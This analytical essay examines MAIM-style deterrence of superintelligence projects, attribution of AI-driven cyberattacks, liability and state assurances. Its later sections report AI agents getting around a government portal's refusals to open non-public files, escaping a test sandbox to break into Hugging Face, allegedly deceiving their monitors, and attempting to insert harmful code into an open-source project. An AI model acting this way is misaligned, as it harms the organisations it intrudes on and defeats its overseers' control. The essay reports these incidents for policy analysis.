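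They offered MAIM both as a prediction and as advice, and critics complained that the two were hard to tell apart. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates them. The prediction is that threats or attacks will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The advice is to get the United States and China to advance slowly together, each still able to sabotage the other, because this is the safest route likely to be available. A reader could accept the prediction and reject the advice.

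### Why states might attack each other's AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a government to act if it sees a rival getting close to superintelligence, because its own survival is at risk whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. The rival may soon have weapons that nobody can match if it keeps control, and the AI may endanger everyone if it doesn't.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, and that even America's allies would have reason to worry about a loss of control.

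They think the most likely route to dominance is an intelligence recursion, because AIs working at machine speed could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, pointed out that China was only about six months behind the United States and might stay close, or steal the best models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that six months could be a very long time once a recursion begins.

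They also think AI projects are easy to disrupt. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres too large and hot to put underground easily. In 2025 they considered security at most labs "remarkably lax". A powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Developers could protect themselves better, but this would take time and money away from their effort to stay ahead.

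*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible responses in order of increasing severity, as an escalation ladder. The rungs are espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, physical attack on AI facilities, and wider hostilities against targets that may have nothing to do with AI. Starting with a milder measure gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that measure is enough.

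Hendrycks and his co-authors call MAIM the default because they think most of this will happen without an agreement. Intelligence services already spy on foreign technology, and military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on it. Treaties and inspections could later make the arrangement more stable.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a simple game that gives the prediction some support. It models a single encounter between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each sabotages the other. The situation becomes even less stable when the model includes "wonder weapons", repeated encounters or pre-emptive strikes.

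However, mutual sabotage is different from mutual deterrence. A deterrent threat has worked if nobody has to carry it out. If both governments sabotage each other constantly, as in the RAND game, each has failed to deter the other from racing and from sabotage.

### Acting first instead of hitting back

Under MAIM, a state faces sabotage while it is still building dominant AI, whereas a superpower under MAD faced ruin only if it used its weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and describe the comparison with MAD as a teaching device. They see a closer parallel in American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. MAIM also has a more modest aim than MAD, since it would only have to hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they could verify better.

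The change in timing makes waiting more dangerous. A government with a secure second strike can wait safely, but one that relies on sabotage may lose its chance for good if the rival gets an AI capable of defending itself. Mazarr therefore says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts" the logic of MAD by making striking first the policy.

The parallel with Iran is also flawed because Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons. A campaign of sabotage between those two countries would therefore carry a risk of nuclear retaliation that the American campaign against Iran did not.

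Analysts also disagree about who the aggressor would be. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. That is a fair answer if one state is openly trying to dominate the others, but it is less helpful if two states are building similar systems and each says its own is defensive, because both could then claim the right to attack.

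### Whether holding back costs less than being sabotaged

Rehman and his colleagues raised another objection to the core of the proposal. They argued that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers sabotage, so it has reason to carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

Some arithmetic makes the objection clearer. Let V be what dominant AI would be worth to a state, s the chance that sabotage stops it, and K any other loss the state should expect from racing, such as wasted investment or a wider war. On average, racing is worth (1 − s)V − K. If holding back means giving up AI altogether, it is worth nothing, so the threat deters only when

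**K > (1 − s)V**

If V is 100, K has to exceed 10 when sabotage works nine times out of ten, and 50 when it works half the time. When K is zero, the state should race unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Sabotage alone is therefore a weak deterrent, and most of the deterrence has to come from the additional losses.

Hendrycks and Khoja give several replies. The best is that states should threaten to sabotage only especially dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and leave ordinary AI development alone. A state that avoided those methods would then keep most of its programme. Suppose that ordinary AI is worth 40 to a state, which would lose this as well if it were caught racing. At even odds of sabotage, the K needed to deter it falls from 50 to 10. This answers Rehman and his colleagues, provided that a state can avoid the targeted methods and believes that its rivals will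 then leave it alone. If it expected a 50 per cent chance of losing its ordinary AI even when it held back, holding back would be worth only 20, and K would have to exceed 30.

Their other replies defend a smaller claim, that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. They say the state would have to spend money protecting its datacentres, which would slow it down. If it refused all negotiation, they add, its rivals would learn that it was hostile and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". The extra spending might well slow the state, but slowing a rival isn't the same as deterring it. The "next steps" against a state that had kept racing despite sabotage would presumably be more severe attacks, which MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

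Threatening a state's AI programme also does little to deter it if that programme is small. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. The United States could not deter Russia by threatening comparable damage to Russian AI, so it would have to threaten something else. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI or stealing their models.

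### Whether sabotage could stop a project in time

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis examined how much sabotage could achieve. MIRI would rather stop the development of smarter-than-human AI altogether, so Abecassis does not object to restraining it, but he doubts that the threat of sabotage is strong enough.

Developers watch training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference before a run ended and could go back to an earlier saved version. Damaging the hardware would be more serious, but the hardware is spread across many sites with different equipment and owners. Abecassis compares this with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. Mazarr goes further and says that neither the United States nor China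 could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players take the roles of governments and companies. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game, though he admits that the sample is small. The outcome of a strike also depends on the organisers' assumptions, so the games are better evidence of what people might try than of what would work.

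If sabotage only delays a project, s is low and K has to be high. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion by argument, saying that the threat would have to rely on attacks against other assets or on general hostilities, which turns deterrence by denial into a more dangerous deterrence by punishment.

The best-known part of Abecassis's critique is about speed. Hendrycks had suggested that an intelligence recursion would take months, giving rivals time to discover and disrupt it. Abecassis notes that others think it could happen too quickly for anyone to respond. Even if it took months, rivals that waited until it began would have little room for error.

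Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They add that if this proved too short, governments could choose an earlier red line, meaning a response threshold that they announce in advance. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about speed, but it depends on forecasts about something that has never happened, and a government would have to stake its survival on them.

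Choosing an earlier line is harder than they suggest. AI research ability develops along with other abilities, so a model that becomes better at ordinary programming will probably also become better at AI research. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its initial training. An earlier line might therefore forbid much of the useful AI that MAIM was meant to permit. It would also require more information about the rival's work, which Abecassis argues makes the case for MAIM circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

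Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that deterrence would provide one. This could be true, but it does not explain how the first inspection would come about if deterrence itself depends on inspections. Espionage might solve this problem if it lets a foreign government see enough to deter a rival without inspections.

### Acting on what a government can see

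*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments would often get this wrong. Counting chips and datacentres misses improvements in software, as DeepSeek's success showed. Progress may also come in bursts, and it is spread across many labs. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States working on frontier models.

The two sides would also differ in how well they could see each other's AI development. Chinese spies face companies with weak security in an open society, while leading Chinese developers work closely with a state that watches its own population. Chinese companies do publish many of their models, which helps foreign analysts, but this shows only what the companies have chosen to release.

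Arnold considers two kinds of mistake. In his example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and begins sabotage. In the opposite case, American spies miss a powerful new model design and China gets superintelligence first. Since missing a real threat could be fatal, a frightened government may choose to risk acting on a false alarm. If each side knows the other is reasoning like this, both have a further reason to attack early.

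Even with good intelligence, a government might often mistake harmless AI projects for bids for dominance. Suppose that ten out of a hundred suspicious projects are real bids, and that analysts recognise eight of them but also wrongly flag 20 per cent of the other ninety. They would then report 26 bids for dominance, of which 18 were harmless projects. Better intelligence would improve the ratio, but the rival would be trying to hide its real bids and might spread false information about them.

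Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem and that MAIM would reduce it through talks and inspections. They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't make the other side's work easier to see. But a false alarm does more damage when a government has already committed to attack. Without such a commitment, officials might investigate, protest or speed up their own programme. Arnold's objection therefore still holds, at least until the inspections exist.

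They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, Delaney says that no one knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but that the uncertainty probably still makes Russia more careful.

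Both examples support a modest amount of ambiguity, but in each the forbidden act is fairly easy to recognise. A gradual increase in automated research may be harder to see than a power cut or an aircraft in foreign airspace. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, acknowledges that the arrival of AGI might not be a distinct event or observable from outside. A government would also have difficulty measuring an intelligence recursion well enough to use it as a red line.

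### Attribution and the victim's response

Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with seven features that they think made MAD work, including clear attribution of attacks and a retaliatory force likely to survive them. They worried that nobody knows whether a state could still strike back after an advanced AI attack, and that AI could imitate another country's methods well enough to hide who was responsible.

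Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. Rivals would disrupt a project because they saw it as a threat, without waiting for an attack. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never find out who was responsible.

This answers the objection about retaliation as Wildeford and Delaney put it. MAIM requires the rival's AI project to be vulnerable, not a protected force that can absorb a first strike.

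The answer about attribution is only half right. Anonymous sabotage can make racing less attractive, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line and that worse will follow. A company whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame its engineers or, if it suspects sabotage, the wrong country. A promise to stop the attacks once the project stops also has to come from somebody, so the saboteur may have to identify itself for the threat to work.

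A state that identified itself as the saboteur would expose itself to retaliation. This is a more serious problem for MAIM than the ones Wildeford and Delaney found in their comparison with MAD, though they mention it elsewhere in the same article. An attack on American datacentres could lead to a wider war or, in the worst case, a nuclear response. The United States might therefore deter the sabotage, since China's leaders could decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than escalation.

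Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the American power grid weakens their argument. If the possibility of nuclear retaliation has discouraged cyberattacks on the grid, it might also discourage cyberattacks on American AI. They would have to show that China would fear superintelligence enough to take a risk it has so far avoided.

A physical attack would be even more dangerous. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile at the United States that Americans would know was non-nuclear. Missiles aimed at a few datacentres could look like the start of a nuclear war.

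### Delaney's estimate

After these exchanges, Delaney restated the prediction as three premises and gave each a probability. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, although the roles could be reversed.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China attacks American AI and delays it by at least six months | about 60% |
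| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent.

The first premise is about what Chinese leaders will believe, whether or not they are right. Delaney counts China as losing nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or the country stops being a great power. He expects Chinese leaders to become much more aware of AI's importance as it improves, and to have good intelligence about American work. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney's 70 per cent estimate therefore depends on Chinese leaders changing their minds before the United States gets too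 far ahead.

Chinese leaders might also decide that China could survive an American lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning the race would let the winner completely dominate the losers. Delaney himself distinguishes an advantage that lets the United States win any conflict from one that lets it win with almost no harm to itself. With only the first kind, the United States might leave China alone, especially if some Chinese nuclear weapons could still reach American cities.

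His second premise requires both that China be willing to attack and that the attacks succeed, and both are uncertain. Six months is a fairly modest delay, and the slower progress Abecassis saw in tabletop games might amount to that. China's willingness is more doubtful. It may fear escalation, or it may hope to catch up by copying or stealing American models, although its shortage of computing power would limit what it could do with them. Strikes on civilian datacentres are also far outside normal international behaviour.

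Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the last point by arguing that norms can change, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are right, but people accepted the logic of nuclear deterrence after they had seen what nuclear weapons do, while MAIM requires governments to accept a new norm and act on it before anybody has seen a superintelligence.

In favour of the third premise, most Americans do not seem to regard dominance through AI as a priority, and nuclear war would frighten them much more. China might also offer to limit its own programme in return, so that an American president could present the slowdown as a safety measure, which would be easier than admitting defeat. But an attack on American soil could bring advocates of war to power, or persuade the government to continue in protected facilities. Washington might also think China was bluffing, because Beijing has issued many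 "final warnings" with little result. Finally, the United States would have to stop something already under way, and Schelling thought it was harder to make someone stop by threatening them than to keep them from starting.

### What the 25 per cent leaves out

Delaney calls the premises "largely independent", but the multiplication does not require independence, because he defines each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. The third estimate therefore has to be the chance that the United States backs down *after China has chosen to attack it*, which may differ from the chance that it would back down in general.

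Delaney recognises part of this, since he says China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to respond strongly. In that case, most attacks that do happen will be against an American government that would yield. The opposite is also possible, because China may most fear a government that would never back down, and therefore be most likely to attack it.

The next table shows how much this could matter. In every row, China would attack 60 per cent of the time overall, and 60 per cent of possible American governments would yield.

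| China attacks a government that would yield | China attacks a government that would not | Chance the United States backs down once attacked | All three premises hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| 80% | 30% | 80% | 34% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 21% |

If Delaney's third estimate already allows for these effects, 25 per cent is the right product. Otherwise the answer could be several points higher or lower, which is a fairly small correction given how rough the three estimates are.

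A larger problem is that Delaney's 25 per cent does not match his definition of success, which is that sabotage and threats slow AI development by at least six months. His second premise already includes a six-month delay, before the United States decides whether to back down. By his own figures, the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down.

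Delaney's three numbers also omit the case in which deterrence works best, though he mentions it in his discussion. If the United States expected an attack and never raced, China would have no reason to attack and the second premise would be false. MAIM could therefore succeed more than 25 per cent of the time.

Deterrence could also fail badly. The same estimates imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks American AI and does real damage, but the United States refuses to back down. Those cases might end in a slower race, a late settlement, or a war between nuclear powers.

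Whether MAIM is desirable depends partly on how one weighs the three outcomes Delaney compares: a nuclear war, a long joint slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without interference. People who think researchers have almost no chance of making superintelligence safe without more time may accept a considerable risk of war to get it. MAIM should be much less attractive to those who are more optimistic about safety or more afraid of nuclear war.

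### How fast AI would have to advance

Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. If AI jumps ahead in days, saboteurs will be too late to stop it. If it improves slowly and rivals stay close together, no single project will justify an attack. MAIM fits best when one country pulls far ahead over months or a few years and others can see it happening. Delaney thinks this is the case in which China would have time to notice the danger and respond.

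Mazarr expects the slow case, in which superintelligence arrives through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country gets a comprehensive advantage all at once. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that they protect, disperse and duplicate their AI facilities so that a first strike would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, an approach inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry.

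Their advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on datacentres remaining vulnerable and therefore calls for limits on hardening them. If Mazarr is right about the pace of progress, resilience is safer, because neither side loses much by giving up the option of sabotage. If he is wrong, a rival could see the hardening of an AI project the way a superpower saw a missile shield in the 1960s, and might attack before it was finished.

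## Who can be deterred: states, private users, companies and agents acting without orders

Arguments about mutual assured AI malfunction mostly concern one government threatening another. But governments also have to deal with criminals who rent AI, companies whose models break into other people's computers, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A threat works only on someone who can be identified, has something to lose, and controls the act.

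A state usually has plenty to lose and can order its own intelligence services to stop, but it is hard to prove that it was behind an attack. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that such agents will reduce the labour that cyberattacks require and make some damaging ones easier, although it expects that states will still want to avoid undue escalation. Using fewer people in an operation also leaves investigators with fewer people to catch or recruit.

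Criminals have money and freedom to lose, but many hide well or live where the police will not arrest them. A terrorist who is willing to die has no reason to fear prison. His suppliers and the government that shelters him may have more to lose, so a threat may work better on them.

A company is much easier to find. It has offices, assets and executives, and it can't easily move to a country beyond the reach of the law. But people dispute whether a company controls a model that does something no employee asked for.

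An AI agent acting without orders is the hardest of the four to deter. It owns nothing, and shutting it down punishes it only if that would frustrate some aim it has. If it did take a threat into account, it might respond by hiding what it was doing. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's models have already concealed misbehaviour and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. Threats therefore have to be aimed at the people who build and run the agent.

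### What attribution has to establish

Attribution has technical, legal and political parts. Technical attribution traces an act to particular machines, accounts and people. Legal attribution determines whose act it was under the law. Political attribution is a government's decision to blame someone. A government may delay that decision even when the evidence is good, to protect an intelligence source or avoid a quarrel.

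Under international law, a private group's hacking counts as the act of a state if the group was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applied a strict version of this test in 1986. It held that the United States had broken the law by arming and training the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this didn't make it responsible for everything the rebels did. Calling a group of hackers "state-sponsored" therefore doesn't establish that the state is legally responsible for a particular attack.

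The technical part of attribution can be easier when the attacker uses a commercial AI model, because the model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. The developer may have the attacker's requests, the model's replies, the times and the account details, while the victim's records show what happened to its own computers. The developer's records may also show whether a person asked for the attack, which is how an investigator would tell AI misuse from an agent acting without orders.

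Sometimes only the developer knows that an intrusion happened. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Two of the three did not know until Anthropic called them, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw*.

This evidence has limits. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own machines leaves no such records with its developer. A customer may use a stolen account. A government may refuse to believe a foreign company's accusation, and the company has a conflict of interest when its own conduct is under investigation.

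### GTG-1002: a state-sponsored user

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity by a group it named GTG-1002, which it concluded was sponsored by the Chinese state (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group tried to get into about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss (*Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*). Anthropic's model Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself.

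People chose to spy and used an AI to do it, so this was AI misuse in the ordinary sense. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and passed its findings to government agencies, as The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* recounts. No government appears to have announced a punishment.

As Anthropic presented it, the technical attribution was fairly specific, but it did not lead to a public threat against the sponsor. One reason may be that states routinely spy on each other and international law has no clear general ban on spying. Knowing who did something does little for deterrence if governments are unwilling to punish that kind of act. Banning the accounts was a form of denial, and Anthropic could do it without having to prove anything to China.

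### The Medicare portal: a foreign company's agent

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, and had given it a question about medical spending. When the site refused some of the agent's requests, it found a way around the refusals, though nobody had told it to. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

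Australia's own systems did not detect the breach. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Tom Williams, Information Age, 2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not notify Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

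In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent's dealings with three other Australian websites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. According to Williams's timeline, however, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the owner of one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

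Prime Minister Anthony Albanese took his complaint to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions" about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. By November the federal police had still not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law, but no court has tested this.

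The government responded mainly by planning new laws. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. It plans to create a regulator that can penalise AI companies, and to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that the offence would apply to a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that anybody ordered the harm.

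Australia will also require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the country's parliament that they would welcome this, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to tell a victim, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties, because a heavy penalty without it would encourage a company to keep quiet about an incident that only it knows about.

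### Hugging Face: five days without a culprit

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, agents got out of the supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

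Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models had carried it out, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). In the meantime, according to Open Forum's *Running amok*, Hugging Face correctly suspected a frontier AI company because the attacking agent was so sophisticated, but at first thought the attack was deliberate. *Running amok* adds that the suspect was "presumably" a Chinese lab, though the remark it quotes from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, names no country. A defence ministry attacked in the same way could have retaliated against the wrong country within those five days.

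Delangue said on 31 July that his company would not take legal action for the time being. Alabama's attorney general, however, sent OpenAI a subpoena, and in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes the agent had left for itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

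California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, OpenAI had used a flawed environment and lacked proper oversight when it tested models it knew to be dangerous. He says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give his office details of all the incidents it knew about. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. A court has yet to rule on the allegations.

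### Making companies pay for accidents

The law does not yet treat an AI agent like an employee. Law professor Gabriel Weil points out in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI would be liable if a member of its staff had broken into Hugging Face. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

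Criminal liability looks difficult to establish. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, considers a part of the American computer-crime statute that covers someone who intentionally gets into a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that it is reckless to task a model with exploiting software flaws while its safeguards are off and it has some access to the internet. But the statute also requires intentional access, and OpenAI could answer that no person intended any access. In a 2021 case, a court accepted at an early stage a claim that a carmaker had the necessary intent when its remote software update caused unintended damage, but the carmaker had at least chosen to send the update.

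A civil suit for negligence is more promising because the standard of proof is lower and the question is whether the company took reasonable care. J.B. Branch stresses in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026) that OpenAI chose which capabilities to build, how to test them and which safeguards to leave off. On this view, the company controlled the risk even though it did not order the attack. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, expects foreseeability to be easier to prove in future cases now that such an attack has happened.

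Mondaq's article goes further and proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts sometimes impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, but one factor is whether reasonable care could have removed the risk. If better isolation would have kept the agents off the internet, as California's complaint implies, that supports a finding of negligence and weakens the case for strict liability.

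Liability deters carelessness only if the company expects to pay. Suppose safer testing costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a $500 million accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. This would prevent $20 million of harm on average, so a company that always paid for its accidents would have reason to spend the money. If victims could trace the harm and win in court only a third of the time, the testing would save the company less than $7 million in damages on average, and the company would do better to skip it. Mandatory reporting helps because it makes the harm easier to trace.

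The penalties also have to be large enough to matter to the company. California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties could reach $400,000. A court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests its models, which could cost far more.

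### What a state owes for acts it did not order

A foreign victim may have little chance of suing an AI company successfully, particularly in a rival country, but it can still ask that country's government to act. International law obliges states not to knowingly let their territory be used to violate other states' rights.

The leading case arose in 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. By the same reasoning, the victim of an AI attack could hold a government responsible for ignoring a danger without proving that it ordered the attack.

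Whether the US government is to blame depends largely on what it knew. OpenAI itself did not record the Medicare breach until August, so it would be hard to blame the government for failing to stop it in June. The argument would be stronger next time, because if California is right about the 80 losses of control, American officials can hardly say they had no reason to expect another. Governments also disagree about how far this duty binds them in cyberspace, and the version they endorsed at the United Nations in 2015 is voluntary.

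A government can less easily deny responsibility for an agent it runs itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test sessions. The worst of these, according to Mondaq's article, was an agent's attempt to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project. International law treats the conduct of a state's agencies as the state's own, even if they exceed their instructions. How this rule applies to software is unsettled, but if the code had damaged computers abroad, Britain could not have called it the act of a private company.

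Nuclear strategy offers a tougher precedent. Terrorists would probably need a state's help to get a nuclear weapon, because they could hardly make the nuclear material themselves. The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review therefore promised to hold "fully accountable" any state or group that helped terrorists obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, including by financing or sheltering them. Even if the terrorists could not be deterred, a state that supplied them might be, because it would risk retaliation against its own country.

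A government could make a similar threat against any state that knowingly gave a terrorist group a dangerous AI model or the computers to run it, but the threat would be harder to enforce. Nuclear material is scarce, and its composition can help investigators work out where it came from. An AI model can be copied in secret any number of times, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download. If terrorists used one of these published models, it would be hard to argue that a state had armed them.

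The threat also works badly when terrorists steal what they need from a careless state. A government that expected retaliation for a theft would be tempted to hide it, just when other countries most needed its help. Governments therefore have reason to treat a deliberate transfer more severely than a theft that the victim promptly reports.

### Denial when there is nobody to threaten

If the attacker is anonymous, suicidal or an agent acting without orders, the defender can still try to make the attack fail. After GTG-1002, Anthropic updated its detection systems to spot similar misuse. After the Medicare breach, Australia's minister for government services asked for the data on the old portal to be moved to a better-protected site. A developer can also keep its test environments off the internet, which protects people who don't know a test is taking place.

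Denial has to be fast. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a software vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread for more than three times that long.

### When accountability provokes conflict

Holding states accountable for accidents could start the conflicts it is meant to prevent. News of the Medicare breach broke while Chinese President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert wrote that the breach raised the prospect of AI causing hostile actions "without a political decision behind them". Australia is an American ally, the data were not sensitive and Albanese could call the direct effects minor. But if an American agent got into a Chinese military network, it might look like preparation for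 war, and China might not believe it was an accident.

If China retaliated as though Washington had ordered the intrusion, it would punish a government that had no decision to reverse. It would also weaken deterrence by raising q, the chance of being punished despite holding back, in the earlier inequality. The accused government might itself be a victim if a third party had tampered with its AI. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, examines how such attacks could affect attribution and escalation.

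Always accepting the excuse that an AI agent acted without orders would also be dangerous. A government could order an attack and call it a failed test, so victims would have good reason to doubt even honest explanations.

A reasonable compromise is to hold the state responsible for what it does once it learns of the accident. It should stop the agent, warn the victim, preserve the developer's records and make sure somebody pays for the damage. A hotline could carry the warning, but the records matter more because they may show whether anyone gave the order. A guilty government could forge them or blame a company, so the victim would want an investigator it trusted to examine the originals. American officials might be very reluctant to let a Chinese investigator read the logs of an unreleased American model, even if the logs would prove that the United States had not ordered an attack.

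## Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe when the capability is kept

A government with good records may be able to prove what its AI did last month. It is harder to prove what it will do with its AI in future, but deterrence requires its rivals to believe that it will hold back if they do. States will also want to keep their AI because it has many uses besides war. They therefore need assurance without disarmament, meaning a believable promise of restraint from a state that keeps the capability its rival fears.

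### Four kinds of assurance

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, defines assurance as an attempt by one or more states to convince others that it will not harm their security, or will not allow anyone else to harm it. He calls the first a negative assurance and the second a positive one. People use the word for four different promises:

| Kind | Recipient | What the sender promises |
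|---|---|---|
| Assurance paired with a threat | The target of the threat | "If you comply, I won't punish you" |
| Reassurance | An adversary | "I don't intend to attack you" |
| Alliance assurance | An ally | "I will help to defend you" |
| Non-proliferation assurance | States that forgo nuclear weapons | Not to use nuclear weapons against them, or to help them if someone else does |

Reassurance is easy to confuse with the promise that accompanies a threat. A state that offers reassurance says it means no harm, while a state that makes a threat does mean harm in some circumstances and wants the target to know it. Luke Stover's *Effective Assurance* describes the promise paired with a threat as a carrot to go with the stick. Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) says it is neither, because it only makes the stick conditional. The distinction matters when a target complies to escape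 sanctions. A government that sees lifting them as a reward may feel free to delay, but the target will see the delay as a broken promise.

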